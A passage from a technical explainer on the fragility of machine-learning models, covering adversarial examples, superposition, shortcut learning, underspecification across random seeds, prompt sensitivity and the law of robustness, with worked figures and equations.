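
Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 3.7% to 42.2%, so the training procedure cannot be the only source of fragility. But the gain vanished under the stronger attack. Crawford and colleagues found that most successful attacks at that strength again exploited brittle patterns shared by separately trained networks. They attribute this to robust features being partly built from non-robust ones, so that a network trained on the rebuilt images can learn the brittle parts again.

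Brittle patterns in the data would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because both networks would have learned the same patterns. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images that they had altered using ResNet-50, a widely used image network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

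Together, the experiments are good evidence that natural photographs contain predictive patterns too faint for people to notice, and that ordinary networks learn them. They don't measure how much of a network's normal accuracy depends on such patterns, or show that every adversarial example exploits one. Ilyas and colleagues say that other causes may exist.

### Brittle patterns without an attacker

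According to Ilyas and colleagues, non-robust features help a network classify ordinary photographs but mislead it when someone tampers with the image. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Natural Jammers* that such features also mislead networks on unaltered images. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, and sorted the photographs by which network was right.

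| | Robust network right | Robust network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary network right** | 33,071 (66.1%) | 5,002 (10.0%) |
| **Ordinary network wrong** | 2,140 (4.3%) | 9,787 (19.6%) |

The ordinary network has the higher average accuracy, 76.1% against 70.4%, so it would rank first on a leaderboard. Its 5.7-point lead is the difference between the 10.0% of photographs that only it gets right and the 4.3% that only the robust network gets right. Zhang and colleagues call the images that only the robust network gets right "jammed". Across the three network designs in the main comparisons, 4.3% to 5.0% of images were jammed.

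To test whether brittle patterns were responsible, they filtered out the finest detail in the images, where such patterns mostly lie. The ordinary network then classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly. On the 5,002 images that only this network had classified correctly, a stronger filter cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%, which fits the view that it had relied on fine detail to classify them.

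However, the harmful detail misled the network only in combination with the picture it came from. When the researchers transplanted it from jammed images into photographs that both networks classified correctly, it transferred the wrong answer in only 0.17% of cases. When they reassembled a jammed image from its own parts, the wrong answer returned 99.9% of the time. This is more complicated than the artificial task, where each weak feature has the same meaning in every input.

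Brittle patterns probably explain only some of the jammed images. Any two networks with different training will disagree about some photographs, and because the ordinary network starts out wrong on all of these images, altering them can only raise its score. The filter restored 31.8% of the jammed images, which is about 680 photographs, or 1.4% of the validation set. Cropping 2% from the edges moved 738 images out of the jammed set and 873 new ones in, as we would expect if many of them were borderline cases. But the errors are not all near-ties, because the ordinary network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 0.52, slightly higher than the robust network's confidence in the right ones (0.46).

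### Adversarial examples that use no pattern in the data

Crawford and colleagues asked how many adversarial examples exploit brittle patterns. They trained four more copies of a network, changing only the random numbers used to start training. Because the copies trained on the same data, they should learn much the same patterns. If an altered image fools the original network and also changes the copies' answers, the alteration has probably changed a pattern in the data. If the copies' outputs hardly change, the alteration exploits a flaw specific to the original network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

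The proportion fell sharply as the attack got stronger. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the copies barely reacted to 64% of the successful attacks that changed each pixel by at most one level. The share was 40% at three levels, 15% at five, and 0.2% at eight. Blind spots apparently need smaller changes than brittle patterns do, but an attack allowed larger changes mostly finds brittle patterns.

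Two further results suggest that these are different weaknesses. The researchers made adversarial examples designed not to affect the copies, then shifted, rotated and recoloured them slightly. About 86% went back to their correct label, compared with under 5% of ordinary adversarial examples. When the researchers repeated the relabelling experiment with these images, the new networks reached only 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with labels chosen by rule. This is about what guessing would give, so the alterations contained nothing to learn.

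The measure would wrongly count a real pattern as a bug if only one of the five networks learned it. Even so, the brittle-pattern account seems to explain most strong attacks and to leave many of the weakest ones unexplained.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that brittleness comes from the way a network stores its features, whether or not the features themselves are brittle. A layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and researchers often assume that each feature, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. But if most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more features by letting their directions overlap a little, which is called superposition.

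When feature directions overlap, one feature slightly activates others. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps with 100 other directions by 0.05 each. In an ordinary picture, perhaps three of those features are present at a strength of 0.1, adding $3\times0.1\times0.05=0.015$ to the "cat" signal. The network can learn a threshold that suppresses this small amount. An attacker who adds all 100 features at the same strength adds $100\times0.1\times0.05=0.5$. As with the 900 weak features, the attacker coordinates many negligible effects so that they add up.

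Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. They controlled how much superposition the networks used by changing how often features were present in the data. Vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, apart from one dip where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as robust ones.

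The evidence from real networks is much less direct, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly, using the error of a second network trained to separate a layer's activity into features. This error was lower for adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, suggesting that they had less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351. Their theory predicts both results, but adversarial training changes many things about a network, and they accept that there may be other causes.

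They can also explain the relabelling experiment. On their view, an adversarial alteration contains traces of many useful features that interfere with the target, so a network trained on such alterations learns something useful. Both theories predict the result, so we can't use it to choose between them.

If superposition turned out to be the main cause of fragility, we would not need to assume that bulk data contain brittle patterns. Choosing for average performance would still matter, because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. Their interference therefore adds little to the mean loss, and training does little to separate them. Gorton and Lewis suggest, as an intuition they have not derived, that ordinary training minimises average interference while adversarial training minimises worst-case interference.

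### Hospital markers and other shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on data like the training data but does not reflect the intended task. Many shortcuts are obvious once someone looks for them, and ordinary changes can break them, such as taking the same kind of photograph in another building.

In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with only about 1% of the NIH images, so anything that revealed the hospital also predicted the disease. X-rays contain many such clues, including the metal markers that technicians place in the corner to show left and right. A network they trained to recognise the source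 of an image was right more than 99.9% of the time.

Each pneumonia model's score was the probability that it ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A model trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana University. Ranking the two hospitals' pooled images by hospital alone would have scored 0.861.

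Zech and colleagues then varied how useful the shortcut was by selecting training images so that the two hospitals had either equal rates of pneumonia or rates that differed tenfold. With the tenfold difference, the score on held-out images from the same hospitals rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. This is unusually direct evidence for the argument, because the researchers made an unreliable pattern more predictive, and the network used it and got a higher average score.

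### Texture and shape

Texture is the best-known candidate for a shortcut in everyday photographs. Geirhos and colleagues, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), started from the observation that networks limited to small patches of an image could still do well on ImageNet. CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are image models that build up their answer from local patches. If fur is enough to identify a cat, learning the cat's outline as well does not raise a network's average score.

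Researchers made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the silhouette of a cat filled with elephant skin. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), people who saw hundreds of these images almost always named the shape, while four image classifiers tended to name the texture.

Later researchers have questioned what this test measures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) points out that the score is relative, so a network can score higher for shape by recognising shapes better or merely by recognising textures worse. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) avoids the forced choice by suppressing shape, texture or colour separately and measuring how much accuracy falls. By this measure, convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the form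 of an ear or a paw, and newer designs and training methods reduce this dependence considerably. The cue that models rely on most also varies by field, and models for medical images rely more on colour.

Accuracy on shape and texture separately is more informative than the preference between them alone. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested people and five leading networks on images that showed only an object's outer contour and a conflicting texture. The networks favoured shape slightly, naming it correctly in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%. When told which cue to name, people were correct in 87% of trials for shape and 56% for texture. The tests differed because the networks could not be told which cue to use, but people's accuracy on shape alone was higher than the networks' accuracy on both cues combined.

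A much larger comparison supports this. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes an *iScience* study in which Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, turning some into black silhouettes, some into patches of texture with no outline, and others into a field of many small copies of the object, which keeps the inner detail but destroys the overall shape. No network reproduced the human pattern across all the conditions, and every network did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

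These results conflict less than the titles suggest. Ear shape and fur texture are both local features, and the studies broadly agree that networks use an object's overall form less than people do. The cause is less clear. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, blames the design of convolutional networks and argues that more data will not solve the problem. If that is right, choosing models by average score would be at most a partial cause, because the candidates would all have the same weakness. But the improvement from newer designs and training methods suggests that the weakness is not unavoidable, and developers who choose models by their average score on ordinary photographs have little reason to look for ones without it.

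### The preference for simple patterns

A network may not use every pattern that predicts the label. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half. Every image in one class showed a 0 and a car, and every image in the other showed a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

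The networks learned the task almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the digits at random, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, even though the photographs were still enough to determine the answer. When they replaced the photographs instead, accuracy hardly changed. The networks had learned to tell a 0 from a 1, which is easier than telling a car from a truck, and had learned essentially nothing from the photographs.

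In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, the most accurate rule combines all the available evidence and is fragile because most of that evidence is brittle. The networks here were instead fragile because they used too little of the evidence. A network that used both halves could have stayed correct when one half changed.

Shah and colleagues found that networks sometimes relied on a simple pattern even when a more complex one predicted the label better. Choosing by average score would then help if one of the candidate models had learned the complex pattern. It could not help with the digits and photographs, because a model that used the digit, one that used the photograph and one that used both would all score 100% on a held-out test.

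## Why equal test scores can hide unequal robustness

In the task with digits and photographs, models with the same held-out score could differ in whether they stayed accurate when the digit changed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that this is common. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with practically the same held-out score. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other inputs.

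If $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models that a procedure could produce, the near-equal candidates are

$$\mathcal{F}^*=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : R(f)\le R_{\min}+\varepsilon\}$$

where $R$ is the standard risk, $R_{\min}$ is the lowest risk any model in $\mathcal{F}$ reaches, and $\varepsilon$ is a difference too small to matter. Robust risk can vary a lot within this set. A developer who looks only at the held-out score has no reason to prefer one member to another, so details such as the random starting parameters decide which one the developer gets.

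### When the best score requires a misleading pattern

The task with 900 weak features was different because its most accurate rule had to use the brittle features. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. Their example is a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. If the surgeon knew something that the photograph doesn't otherwise show, the ink adds information, and the most accurate model for those pictures has to use it.

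Repeating the training helps to distinguish a structural failure from underspecification. If the best score requires a misleading pattern, every copy of the model should have the same weakness, whereas an underspecified procedure should produce copies with equal scores and different weaknesses. A shared weakness doesn't prove that the failure is structural, however, because networks of one design may all learn the same simple pattern. A developer who also requires stability must accept a lower test score if the failure is structural, but may lose nothing if the procedure is underspecified.

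### Two epidemics with the same beginning

D'Amour and colleagues first illustrate the problem with a standard epidemic model that has only two adjustable parameters. In a population of $N$ people, $S$ are susceptible and $I$ are infected. The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people an infected person would infect each day if everyone else were susceptible, and $D$ is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious:

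$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S-\frac{I}{D}$$

At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and the second equation becomes $dI/dt=(\beta-1/D)\,I$. Infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately.

Infections peak when recoveries catch up with new cases, which happens when $S/N$ has fallen to $1/(\beta D)$. Writing $R_0=\beta D$ for the number of people each early case infects, the share of the population infected at the peak is

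$$1-\frac{1+\ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

Suppose two parameter settings both start from 10 cases in a city of a million people.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate $\beta$ | 0.3 a day | 0.7 a day |
| Infectious period $D$ | 10 days | 2 days |
| Early growth rate $\beta-1/D$ | 0.2 a day | 0.2 a day |
| Infected after two weeks | about 164 | about 164 |
| People infected by each early case | 3 | 1.4 |
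| Infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |

After two weeks the forecasts are still practically identical, but setting A later leads to about 300,000 people infected at the same time and setting B to about 45,000. More case counts from those two weeks would hardly help to choose between the settings. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data, the forecast depended on their initial guess for $D$. The simulated data came from the same equations, so the model itself was correct. Epidemiologists get around this problem by using outside information, such as studies of how long patients stay infectious.

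### Fifty copies of an image network

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times. They changed only the random seed, a number that fixes random choices such as the starting parameters. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from a single pretrained version. They tested every copy on ImageNet-C, a benchmark of heavily distorted ImageNet test photographs, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

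| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Accuracy varied more than twenty times as much among the fifty copies of ResNet-50 on pixelated images as on clean ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best copy would get about 25% of the pixelated images right and the worst about 14%. Luck with individual images can't explain this spread, because with 50,000 images it would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.2 percentage points.

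A copy's accuracy on clean images did not predict its accuracy on any of the corruptions, and its accuracy on one corruption did not predict its accuracy on another. Fifty copies are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but a weak one would be of little help in picking the most stable copy.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) helps to explain why the clean score was so uninformative. Jordan trained a small network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the runs that did best on one half beat the average by only 0.02 points on the other. The runs had nearly the same true accuracy, and their test scores differed mostly by luck. Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy would vary with unlimited test images. The standard deviation was 0.03 points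 on ordinary ImageNet images and 0.26 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same categories. The copies therefore varied on the drawings in a way that didn't show up in their ordinary scores, though by far less than the spread on pixelated images.

Copies of ResNet-50 had similar accuracy on ObjectNet but often made different errors. On average, two copies gave different answers to 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of the ImageNet pictures from the same categories.

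Judging by these copies, underspecification explains a small part of the networks' fragility. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's score by about 56 points, and the best copy probably scored only about 5 points above average on pixelated images. All fifty copies shared most of that loss, so a developer who found the best one would still have a model that handles such images poorly. D'Amour and colleagues reply that changing the seed explores only a little of $\mathcal{F}^*$, because developers make many other arbitrary choices, such as the batch size and the schedule of training steps. That seems likely, but this experiment did not measure it.

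They also analysed small, deliberate changes, using a simplified network whose first layer stays at its random starting values. A slight shift of all the inputs, chosen to harm one such network, can triple its error while hardly affecting another network with the same score. Crawford and colleagues seem to have found the same effect in practice, with adversarial bugs that fooled one network but had almost no effect on its copies.

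### Cameras, populations and hospital routines

The retinopathy experiment is closest to the problem in the Thai clinics. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model on retinal photographs from the United States and India, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. The copies' scores varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Small samples give noisier scores, and the new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference was still statistically significant after allowing for this (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that bought the new camera could therefore get trustworthy confidence figures from one copy and misleading ones from the other, with no way to tell from the standard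 test which copy to trust.

A similar experiment with ten copies of a skin-condition model was much less conclusive. Accuracy seemed to vary more between copies for some skin types than for the test set as a whole, but chance could easily explain most of this. Only one of the four skin types tested had a p-value below 0.05 (0.03, with 798 images), which is weak evidence given the number of tests.

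The genetic example uses linear models, so the problem is not limited to neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues predicted the pressure inside people's eyes from their age, sex, body mass index and genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, which makes it hard to tell a variant that affects eye pressure from one that is inherited with it. Geneticists therefore sort the variants into clusters and use one from each. The researchers found 129 clusters and built 1,000 predictors, each using a different selection of one variant per cluster.

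The 1,000 predictors were trained on 82,309 people classed as British by genetic similarity. Their errors were all similar on another 9,662 British people, but were larger and varied far more on 14,898 people outside that group. The rank correlation between the predictors' errors in the two test groups was only 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. The usual method of choosing representatives did slightly better on the British group but had no advantage on the other group.

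Models with equal scores can also disagree about individual patients. D'Amour and colleagues used US veterans' hospital records to train 15 versions of a model that warns of acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Most patients have blood tests in the morning, but the sickest are tested at other hours too, so the time of a test partly reflects how worried the staff are. To see how far the models relied on this, the researchers changed the recorded times and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. They compared two versions that differed only in their random seed. For records moved from the early morning to the afternoon, one version withdrew 1,400 of its warnings and the other withdrew 1,206, but they had only 423 of these in common.

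In a further trial, the researchers left the time of day out of the training data, and the model scored about as well as the others (0.368, against 0.346 to 0.366). But an extra output layer could still predict the time of day from the model's internal activity with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the records reveal it, so removing a suspect input does not guarantee that a model stops using the pattern.

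### Language and speech models

D'Amour and colleagues also studied BERT, a language model from 2018. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the main test. Their scores varied much more on most of the stress tests, which are built to check requirements that the average score does not measure. Some stress tests added misspellings, and others added empty phrases such as "and true is true".

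For most stress tests, the main score barely predicted which models would do well. Spelling errors were an exception, with rank correlations of about 0.4, so choosing by the main score would have helped a little. A held-out average can therefore reveal something about fragility, though usually not much.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a much sharper contrast in speech recognition. They adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a language model that takes audio, six times on 460 hours of LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, using a different seed each time. Every run began from the same parameters, so the seed changed little besides the order of the data and which connections training switched off at random. On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the six models' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a collection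 of volunteers' recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the best LibriSpeech score did worst.

The same pattern appeared in a version with a decoder four times as large, where results from three seeds differed by 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice. Training on more data of more varied quality reduced the seed's effect on error gaps between groups of speakers but did not remove it.

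Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated the training of small text models more times than would be affordable with a large one. They pretrained 278 small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Then they fine-tuned each one to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The fine-tuning examples never mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test did.

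Accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%, although the models' pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other. Models with lower loss did somewhat better (a correlation of −0.41), but the 27 with the lowest loss included only two of the 15 best, about what a random pick would give. Most models did well on new unmixed examples (median accuracy 89%), whether or not they could handle the mixed ones.

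Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal representations. Training a poor model to match a good model's internal activity raised its accuracy on mixed examples to about 28%, while training it to match the good model's outputs left it near 7%. They also found differences between seeds in real language models. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, ten copies of Pythia-410M correctly answered between 30% and 54% of questions that required combining two facts. These tests involve new combinations rather than small changes such as typos, so they support the general argument about equal scores more than any specific claim about robustness.

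### Where the effect is small or the scores differ

Some procedures return much the same model every time. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) compared four models for chest X-rays, fine-tuning each with three further seeds and scoring it on five tests. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.001 or less for two of the models, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.014 for the most variable. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, but the result suggests that developers have to measure underspecification for each procedure rather than assume it.

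Some training procedures are an exception because their test scores really do differ between runs. When Jordan fine-tuned the large version of BERT 1,000 times on a small dataset, its true accuracy varied by about 2 points between runs, ten times as much as the smaller version's. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) also found large differences between seeds on several standard language tasks, and in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) retraining changed a language model's score by about twice the benchmark's sampling error. In such cases, choosing by average score can at least weed out bad runs.

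The models are a further limitation. ResNet-50 and BERT are now old, and even the larger speech model has only about 8 billion parameters. Yang and Park say they don't know whether their result holds at larger scales, and no one is likely to pretrain a leading chatbot dozens of times to test it. The effect persisted in BiT, even though BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on every corruption in the table. This suggests that scale alone doesn't remove it.

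### Choosing by something other than the score

If a stable model is among the candidates, a developer needs some other way to find it. Averaging the predictions of all the candidates avoids the choice, and it improved accuracy on clean images in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment. But on pixelated images, the average of all 50 ResNet-50 copies remained less accurate than the best single copy, because the weaker copies reduced its accuracy.

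Several methods try to predict a model's accuracy on new images without the correct answers, using signs such as the model's confidence or how often it agrees with other models. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these methods with 1,444 models and 29 datasets. Most worked well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural changes, such as new camera locations or backgrounds. Many of the models had different designs, and near-identical copies are presumably harder to tell apart.

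The most direct approach is to measure each candidate model's stability and keep the most stable one. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) tested whether models that are more stable on one test set are also more stable on another, using mathematical proofs that a model's answer stays the same under small changes to its input. Among models trained on handwritten digits with different random seeds, those that did best on one test set also did best on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For models trained on Mars Frost, another image dataset, the correlation was weak at the size of change reported, so a model that was unusually stable on one set of images could be unremarkable on the next.

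## Why small changes can move a model's output so far, and what stability costs

In the artificial task with 900 weak features, a shift of 0.2 did so much damage because it moved all the features together. A photograph contains far more than 900 numbers, so the total effect can still be large even if each number changes much less.

### Adding up small changes

A linear score multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds the results. Suppose every value can change by up to $\varepsilon$. The score rises most if the values with positive weights go up by $\varepsilon$ and those with negative weights go down by $\varepsilon$. The total rise is then

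$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i\delta_i=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| .$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ values. An ordinary image file records each value in steps of 1/255 of the brightness range. If every weight has the same size $w$, moving every value one step in the worst direction changes the score by $150{,}528\,w/255$, or about $590w$.

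Whether a shift of $590w$ is enough to change the answer depends on how much scores normally vary. If pixel values varied independently between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would have a standard deviation of about $97w$, and $590w$ would be about six times that. With four times as many pixel values, the ratio would double to about twelve. Real pixels don't vary independently, so the true ratio depends on the pattern of the weights.

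Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples arise mainly because many small input changes add up in models that behave linearly. They argued that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input, because the camera or file has already discarded information on that scale. Their simplest demonstration used a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, raised the error rate to 99%. The shift had to be much larger than 1/255, the precision of an 8-bit pixel, partly because these images have only 784 pixels whose effects can add up.

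### Why random noise misses the worst case

If each of the 150,528 values moves up or down by one step at random, most of the effects cancel. The sum of $d$ random signs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt d$, so the score typically changes by $\sqrt{150{,}528}\,w/255$, or about $1.5w$. The directed change moves the score 388 times as far, although both change every value by the same amount.

More random trials would hardly help, because the chance that a random change reaches even a tenth of the directed effect is less than one in $10^{326}$. A developer could test a million noisy copies of an image and see no errors, even though one directed change would fool the model. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves a similar result for a family of high-dimensional problems, in which the chance of finding a harmful change at random falls exponentially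 as the number of dimensions grows.

A small change can alter a classifier's answer even when an attacker has only limited control over the direction of the change. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that purely random noise must be about $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest directed change to alter a linear classifier's answer, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. If an attacker can choose the worst change within a randomly selected 1% of the dimensions, the change needs to be only about ten times the minimum length and may still be invisible.

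For the same reason, random noise is a poor substitute for directed changes in training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of images with directed changes. Training it on images with random noise of the same size per pixel lowered the error rate only to 86.2%, while training it on directed changes lowered the rate to 17.9%.

### How far the argument applies to deep networks

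Close to any particular input, we can approximate a deep network with a linear function whose weights are the gradient, meaning the slope of the output with respect to each input value. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to build the fast gradient sign method, which calculates the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The method's success against several kinds of network led them to conclude that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions.

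*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes the linear explanation. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the paper calculates exactly where the pieces meet along a line through the input space. Even a small change to an image crossed into other pieces, and a change in the attack direction usually crossed more of them than a change in a random direction. The paper concludes that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

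That rules out a single linear piece around each input, but we can't infer from the number of pieces how sharply the slope changes between them. An attack that treats the network as linear would rarely work if the slope changed completely after a tiny step. So accumulated small effects probably explain much of the sensitivity, although the simple formula won't give the exact size of a real network's response.

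### Applying the approximation to prompts

A prompt has no pixels to adjust slightly, since even a typo replaces whole tokens. But a language model converts the prompt into lists of numbers, called hidden states, and updates them at every layer. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, apply the same approximation to those numbers. Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the hidden states for two prompts with the same meaning, and let $\pi(y\mid h)$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token $y$. If the two states are close, then approximately

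$$\big|\log\pi(y\mid h_1)-\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\big|\;\le\;\big\|\nabla_h\log\pi(y\mid h_0)\big\|\cdot\|h_1-h_0\| .$$

The first factor on the right is the steepness of the log probability, and the second is the distance between the two prompts inside the model.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters, mostly using multiple-choice questions in twelve templates. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slope became gentler in later layers, but the product of distance and slope still rose. In ResNet-101, an image network they examined, the distance between images of the same class instead shrank through most of its layers.

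In one comparison, typos moved the hidden states further than errors in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and paraphrases moved them least. Liu and Chu think this is because typos break words into different tokens, while a paraphrase that replaces a few words leaves most tokens unchanged. Within each family of models, those with a higher bound tended to do worse on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

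However, the output reaches the bound only if the hidden state moves exactly along the gradient, which an ordinary typo is unlikely to cause. In a hidden state of 3,000 numbers, a move in a random direction would typically produce about a fiftieth of the maximum effect. A high bound therefore means that the output could change a lot, but doesn't prove that it does. The approximation may also be poor over a distance as large as 70, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors. They tested their account more directly by forcing the hidden states of two prompts to match at one layer, which consistently reduced the sensitivity. This supports their account, although we would expect some reduction whenever later layers receive more similar inputs.

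### The law of robustness

A gradient describes a function near one input. The Lipschitz constant covers the whole input space, and is the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the input change that caused it:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\ne x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|} .$$

If a score is 3 above the threshold between two answers and its Lipschitz constant is 10, no input change smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer. The constant depends on how we measure distance. For the linear score with 150,528 weights all equal to $w$, it is $388w$ for straight-line distance and $150{,}528w$ if distance means the largest change to any single input value.

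Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many parameters to fit noisy data with a small Lipschitz constant. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and the labels contain random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A model with $p$ parameters fits below the noise level if its mean squared error on the training examples is at most $\sigma^2-\kappa$ for some positive $\kappa$. To get that low, it has to memorise some of the noise. With high probability, every such model satisfies

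$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\kappa}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the symbol $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

A model with about one parameter per example must therefore have a Lipschitz constant of at least on the order of $\sqrt d$. Keeping the constant from growing with $d$ takes about $nd$ parameters. For 60,000 images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, this means about 47 million parameters rather than 60,000. The theorem assumes that no parameter is enormous and that small changes to the parameters cause only limited changes in the output.

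The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone has seen the data, and asks how likely it is to fit $n$ random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. In high dimensions, a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ has nearly the same value at almost all inputs, so it can't be close to $+1$ on a large share of them and close to $-1$ on another. The chance that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A class of models with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The chance that any of them fits is then at most

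$$e^{p}\cdot e^{-nd/L^2}=e^{\,p-nd/L^2},$$

which is tiny unless $L^2$ is at least about $nd/p$.

The near-constancy of smooth functions is an assumption about the inputs, called isoperimetry. For some constant $c$, any function with Lipschitz constant $L$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\,\big]\le 2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)} .$$

With $d=784$ and $c=L=1$, the chance that the output differs from its mean by 0.2 or more is at most 3 in 10 million. With $L=10$, the formula sets no limit on that chance. The uniform distribution on a high-dimensional sphere meets the condition, as do suitably scaled normal distributions. The theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions, so the data can form clusters.

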